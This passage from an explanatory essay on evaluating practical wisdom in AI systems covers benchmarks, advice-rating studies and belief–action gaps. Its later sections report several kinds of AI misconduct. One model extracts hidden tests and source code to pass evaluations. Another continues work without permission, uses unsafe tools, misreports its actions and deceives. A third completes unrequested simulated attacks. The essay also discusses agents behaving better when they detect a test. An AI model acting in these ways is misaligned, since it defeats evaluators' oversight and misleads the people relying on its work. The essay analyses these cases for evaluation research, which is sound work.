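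Some older evidence points the other way. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that larger models gave better calibrated probabilities of being correct when suitably prompted. Size may improve calibration without helping a system decide when to decline. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the 2025 paper, calls it a misconception that only larger models can avoid hallucinating. One reason is that a system that knows some Icelandic law has to work out which questions it can answer, while one that knows none can safely decline them all.

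The philosophers' objection therefore matters in practice, because a system can recognise the limits of its knowledge and still know little. An evaluator has to test separately how much it knows.

However, ignorance may matter less in an artificial agent that can look things up. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku could be especially suitable for this, because a system that recognises a gap in its knowledge can search for the answer instead of inventing one. They add that it needs some knowledge to search well, such as what the abbreviations in a question mean. For a date or a drug dose, an agent like Ben with a good library might be more useful than Dan. When deciding whether to move an ailing parent into a care home, it could look up the fees and inspection reports, but it would still have to judge how much they matter.

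## Testing what AI systems know and whether they act on it

Examinations of factual knowledge are the easiest of these tests to mark. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to be hard for anyone outside the field, even with a search engine. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions on a much wider range of subjects, though about two fifths are mathematics. Every question has a single answer that a marker can check.

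In November 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam without search or other tools. Stronger models have come out since, and scores on GPQA Diamond are now too close to the maximum to separate them well.

On the factual-knowledge account, scores like these count towards wisdom, although GPQA Diamond leaves out history, philosophy and the arts. They are almost no evidence of wisdom on the living-well account, since Glenda, the cruel scientist, would do very well on GPQA Diamond. Examiners who need agreed answers also have to leave out questions like whether Maryam should speak to her friend.

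*MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, gives some evidence that examination scores don't correlate with practical judgement. Models' scores on it had no clear relation to their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, on tests of mathematics and coding, or in a popularity ranking of chatbots (correlations from −.245 to .216). But the main comparison covered only 14 models, so a moderate correlation could easily have gone unnoticed.

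### Who judges the advice

Advice on life problems has no answer key, so researchers usually ask people to rate it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected four replies to each of 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline: the highest-scoring user comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They recruited 161 teachers, counsellors, personnel staff, fitness trainers and people in similar jobs, and hid the source of each reply from them.

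The raters scored every reply from 1 to 7 for qualities such as clarity, respect and likely effectiveness. They also ranked the four replies twice, once for overall quality and once for how much good the advice would do over several months. They ranked both AI systems' replies above both human comments, and the gap was larger in the long-term ranking. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on everything except avoiding flattery.

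This is reasonable evidence that people who give advice for a living like what these systems write. It is weaker evidence that the advice works, because Kumar and colleagues concede that the raters they call experts may not be experts, and nobody followed the people who had asked for help. Length may also have influenced the ratings, though a short, blunt reply may do more good than a long, balanced one. In the half of the posts that the investigators reused in a second study, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top comments 113.

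The ranking also depended on what raters were asked. In the second study, the investigators had an AI system revise both kinds of reply. Revised human comments ranked first for overall quality, but revised GPT-4o replies ranked first for long-term benefit. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), 178 raters ranked advice by what the person asking would most want now and, separately, by what would help in the longer term. Both rankings are still predictions. To test knowledge of how to live well more directly, an investigator would have to randomly assign people different advice and see how they were doing a year later.

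An adviser replying to a single post also has no chance to ask the kind of question that would expose Smith's mistake about his marriage.

### Scoring reasons as well as verdicts

*MoReBench* scores reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas against written criteria, rather than asking raters which advice they like. Some dilemmas involve advising a person, and others concern what an AI agent should do itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma and 23,018 in all. A criterion might be that the reasoning mentions a particular person's interests, or that it does not recommend something illegal. Each has a weight from −3 (very harmful to include) to +3 (very important to include), and a second expert reviewed each list.

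A language model then checks a system's reasoning against the list. When two experts checked a sample by hand, their agreement was .75, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement on whether reasoning meets the criteria, but it doesn't show whether other philosophers would have chosen the same criteria.

The developers also checked whether the scoring favours one choice over another. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite choices in 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets scored .53 and .55 out of 1. This suggests that an argument's score depends little on which choice it defends, and that even a good essay by an expert falls well short of full marks. The test suits dilemmas in which both choices are defensible. It would work poorly where one choice is clearly wrong, such as handing over someone's savings to a caller who claims to be from the bank.

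The 14 models did much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing considerations against each other. They met 81% of the criteria for the former and 48% for the latter, according to the averages in the results table. (The accompanying text gives 77.5% and 41.5%.)

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low marks have more to do with the test than with the models. A single answer rarely covers every relevant point, so they gave models the experts' task of listing criteria. Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89% of what the experts had listed, while its ordinary answers had scored 71%. They also found that 44% of the experts' lists broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

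The second finding is a serious criticism of the benchmark. The first is harder to interpret, because small models did nearly as well. Llama 3.1 8B's ordinary answers scored only 53.5%, but its lists of considerations covered 86% of the experts' points, compared with 84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a small 2024 model can list the considerations as well as a much stronger one, listing them is probably not the difficult part. Maryam could write down "friendship, the boy's future, the marriage" in a minute and still not know whether to speak. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing criteria and organising an answer are different abilities.

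A sound judgement should also stay the same when the wording of the question changes. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys earlier studies in which models gave contradictory moral judgements when investigators slightly reworded a question or translated it. An evaluator who asks each question only once would miss these contradictions.

Some tests of practical judgement rely on self-ratings instead of having the model make a judgement. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates theoretical from practical rationality, much as Aristotle separated two kinds of wisdom. Its benchmark includes economic games in which models have to make choices, but it measures parts of practical rationality, such as control of emotions, with questionnaires written for people. Self-ratings are a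 doubtful guide to how humble people are in an argument, and an even more doubtful guide to the emotional control of a system that may have no emotions.

### Right reasoning and wrong choices

None of these tests shows what a system does once it has worked out the right course. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple gambling game. The player chooses among buttons with different average payouts, and can learn what a button pays only by pressing it. A player who settles too early on a fairly good button may never find the best one.

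A standard rule for this game, called UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), adds each button's average payout so far to a bonus that is larger the less often the player has pressed that button. The player then presses the button with the highest total. The investigators told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the rule, calculate the totals and act on them. The model played 64 games of 50 presses each.

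In its working, the model identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%. The model seems very like the gambler Paul, who usually knew the right course but seldom took it.

In a further experiment, the investigators made the model try every button at the start, and it then played almost as well as the UCB rule. So it could use information about payouts when it had it, but it seldom looked for more. Training smaller versions of the model with rewards for their winnings made them explore more, and an extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons they tried from 50% to 70%.

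The model may not have known what to do in any strong sense. Schmied and colleagues had told it which rule to use, so perhaps it was only reciting. That doubt matters more to a follower of Ryle than to someone about to give the system a budget, who has still learned that its written reasoning is a poor guide to how it will spend the money. It is unclear how far the result applies to current systems, because the researchers tested only small and medium-sized models. They call for research on larger ones.

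### Stated values and chosen actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared models' actions with their stated values rather than with their calculations. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health in Nigeria, and tested 56 values in each combination. For each value in each combination, a model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, giving 14,784 actions in all. Each of seven models was then asked how far it agreed with the value and, separately, which of the two actions it would choose.

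The choice contradicted the stated value in 14% of cases for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the other models in between. The study describes the alignment as poor and reports "alignment rates" of about .56 for the best model and .18 for the worst. These rates look much worse than the percentages because they are F1 scores, which here depend on how well a model's stated values and choices agree about the minority of values it rejects. GPT-3.5 Turbo could therefore match its stated values 81% of the time and still score .18.

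Some mismatches between the values a model endorses and the actions it chooses may not be faults. In one example, a model agreed that loyalty matters in religious life in the United States. It then chose to criticise members of its religious group in public over beliefs and actions it disagreed with, rather than support them in every instance. A wise person who valued loyalty might well make the same choice.

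The "actions" in this study are also just descriptions that a model chooses between in pairs. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) had models write what they would say in 4,941 situations, which is a little closer to conduct. The dialogue often failed to express the values the models had stated, even when they reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced this gap more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. If this holds more widely, developers can't count on better deliberation alone to produce better conduct.

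### Separating belief from action in an agent

When an agent acts badly, it may have misread the situation, had the wrong goal, or failed to act on its knowledge and goals. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these causes. The agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. It could see the whole grid at every step and made 3,194 decisions.

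The investigators used internal probes to estimate where the model "believed" it was and whether it "believed" it had the key. They inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it made. They could then calculate how much value each move lost, compared with always making the best move for the agent's true position, and split that loss in two:

Expected loss = belief–action gap + value of perfect information

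The belief–action gap is how much an agent loses by not making the move that looks best given its estimated beliefs. The value of perfect information is how much the agent would gain if it were certain of its situation before moving.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

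Reasoning brought the agent's moves closer to its estimated beliefs, although those beliefs were less precise afterwards, as measured by the probes. The total loss fell only slightly, so someone looking only at that figure would have missed most of the improvement.

These figures depend on the inferred values, which are unreliable. After reasoning, the values predicted 45% of the agent's moves in new positions, compared with 29% before reasoning and 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from errors in inferring the agent's values, and Okcu and colleagues say that their measures do not by themselves identify the cause of a failure. Their most vivid evidence doesn't depend on these values. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

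The investigators also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through. When the text also announced a decision, the preference had usually settled hundreds of words earlier, so part of the written deliberation may come after the decision. The text still affects the choice, though. When the investigators inserted reasoning from a different decision, the move the model chose when stopped tended to follow the inserted reasoning.

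The apparent size of the gap between knowing and doing also depends on how the evaluator measures knowing. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested models in games where players lack some of the relevant information, and probes recovered facts such as an opponent's strategy much better than questioning the model did. An evaluator who only questioned the model would have concluded that it didn't know these facts, while one who used probes would have concluded that it knew them but failed to use them. For the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the difference between the two measures largely disappeared in games with two possible actions but returned in games with three.

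### When cheating decides the score

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates an agent's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard software. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that Sol sometimes made intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in one case extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer.

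METR normally counts such attempts as failures, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, and on that rule Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR does not regard either figure as robust. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, so an estimate of 270 hours lies far outside what the tasks can measure. (OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.)

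The same attempts at the same tasks produced two figures, one about 24 times the other, and the difference comes entirely from deciding which conduct to count as success. Finding hidden source code might impress someone interested only in ability, but a customer who wants working software would call it a failure, because a program that passes the tests by looking up the answers may do nothing useful afterwards.

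A cheating rate alone doesn't show a gap between what Sol knows and what it does. An evaluator would also have to ask Sol, separately, whether reading the hidden tests was allowed. If Sol answered yes, it misunderstood the task. If it answered no but had read them anyway, it resembles the reckless man who knows how to live well but doesn't.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

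NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Persistence is usually a virtue in someone who knows what to do, but it can also lead an agent to continue when it should have stopped to ask. An evaluator who counted only finished tasks might have judged GPT-6.1 Astra the better agent. These reports rest on the company's own account and give no failure rates, so they are better evidence of what OpenAI was unwilling to release than of how the model compares with others.

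### Anthropic's constitution and ethical practice

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a long document on how it wants its models to think and behave. Anthropic cares less about whether Claude can defend a moral theory than whether it knows how to act well in a particular situation, a standard that the village grandmother would meet and a professor of ethics might not. It also notes that many people with little interest in moral theory handle real situations wisely and skilfully.

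The constitution therefore supports the living-well and action accounts over the factual-knowledge account. It gives evaluators a reason to give more weight to what Claude does than to its moral reasoning scores, but it only states an aim and is not evidence that Claude achieves that aim.

The need for human oversight makes it harder to say what an agent should have done. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even above its other ethical judgements. If Claude disagrees with an instruction, it should raise concerns or decline to continue, and avoid drastic action on its own initiative. Suppose an agent managing a clinic's appointments notices that a cancelled scan was urgent, but it has no permission to rebook scans. It tells the receptionist, who ignores the warning. An evaluator who checks only whether the patient got the scan will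 record a failure, although the agent did what its developer, and perhaps most patients, would want from a machine whose judgement nobody has yet verified.

### What a wrong action leaves open

The clinic's agent had instructions that ruled out the best result. Other wrong actions can look the same to an observer but have quite different causes.

| Why the agent went wrong | Example | How an evaluator could check |
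|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | It does not know that the scan was urgent | Tell it, and see whether its action changes |
| A wrong aim | It is trying to keep the schedule full | Set up a case where a full schedule and the patient's good conflict |
| Bad luck | It rebooks the scan, and the scanner breaks down | Judge the decision on what it could have known, over many cases |
| Instructions | It has no permission to rebook | Give it permission and repeat the case |

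These checks work best together. An agent that ignores an urgent scan, even though it knows the facts and has permission to act, probably has the wrong aim or fails to act on its own judgement. Asking it beforehand what it ought to do helps to tell which. If it says the patient comes first and then does nothing about the cancellation, it is failing to act on its judgement.

Right actions need the same scrutiny. Rosa acted well because her sister insisted on it, and a filter that blocks dangerous requests can likewise make an AI system act well. The UK's AI Security Institute switched off OpenAI's cyber filters when it tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model. Without them, according to The Next Web, the early version completed a simulated attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mint notes that the institute stressed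 that no real systems were attacked. It is worth knowing how the model behaves both with its filters, as customers use it, and without them, since filters can fail.

The problem is harder if the agent can tell when it is in a test. Suppose an agent does the right thing 95% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 70% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will score 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If it wrongly suspects a test 10% of the time in ordinary use, it will do the right thing in only 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 70% = 72.5% of decisions there. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

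The opposite error is also possible. An agent that correctly concludes that a hospital's computer is simulated may attack it because no patient can come to harm. It might never attack a real one, but the evaluator can't rely on this, because an agent willing to attack whatever it thinks is unreal will do serious damage the first time it mistakes a real hospital for a simulation.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing or observing it. To check this, an evaluator could run matched cases that differ only in how much they look like a test, for example by replacing an obviously invented company's records with a real company's. She could also compare the agent's behavior in tests with a sample of its work for real customers. In real use she can't change one fact at a time, and she often won't know what the agent should have done. But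 if it asks permission in every test and hardly ever asks a customer, she can tell that its behavior differs, whatever the reason.
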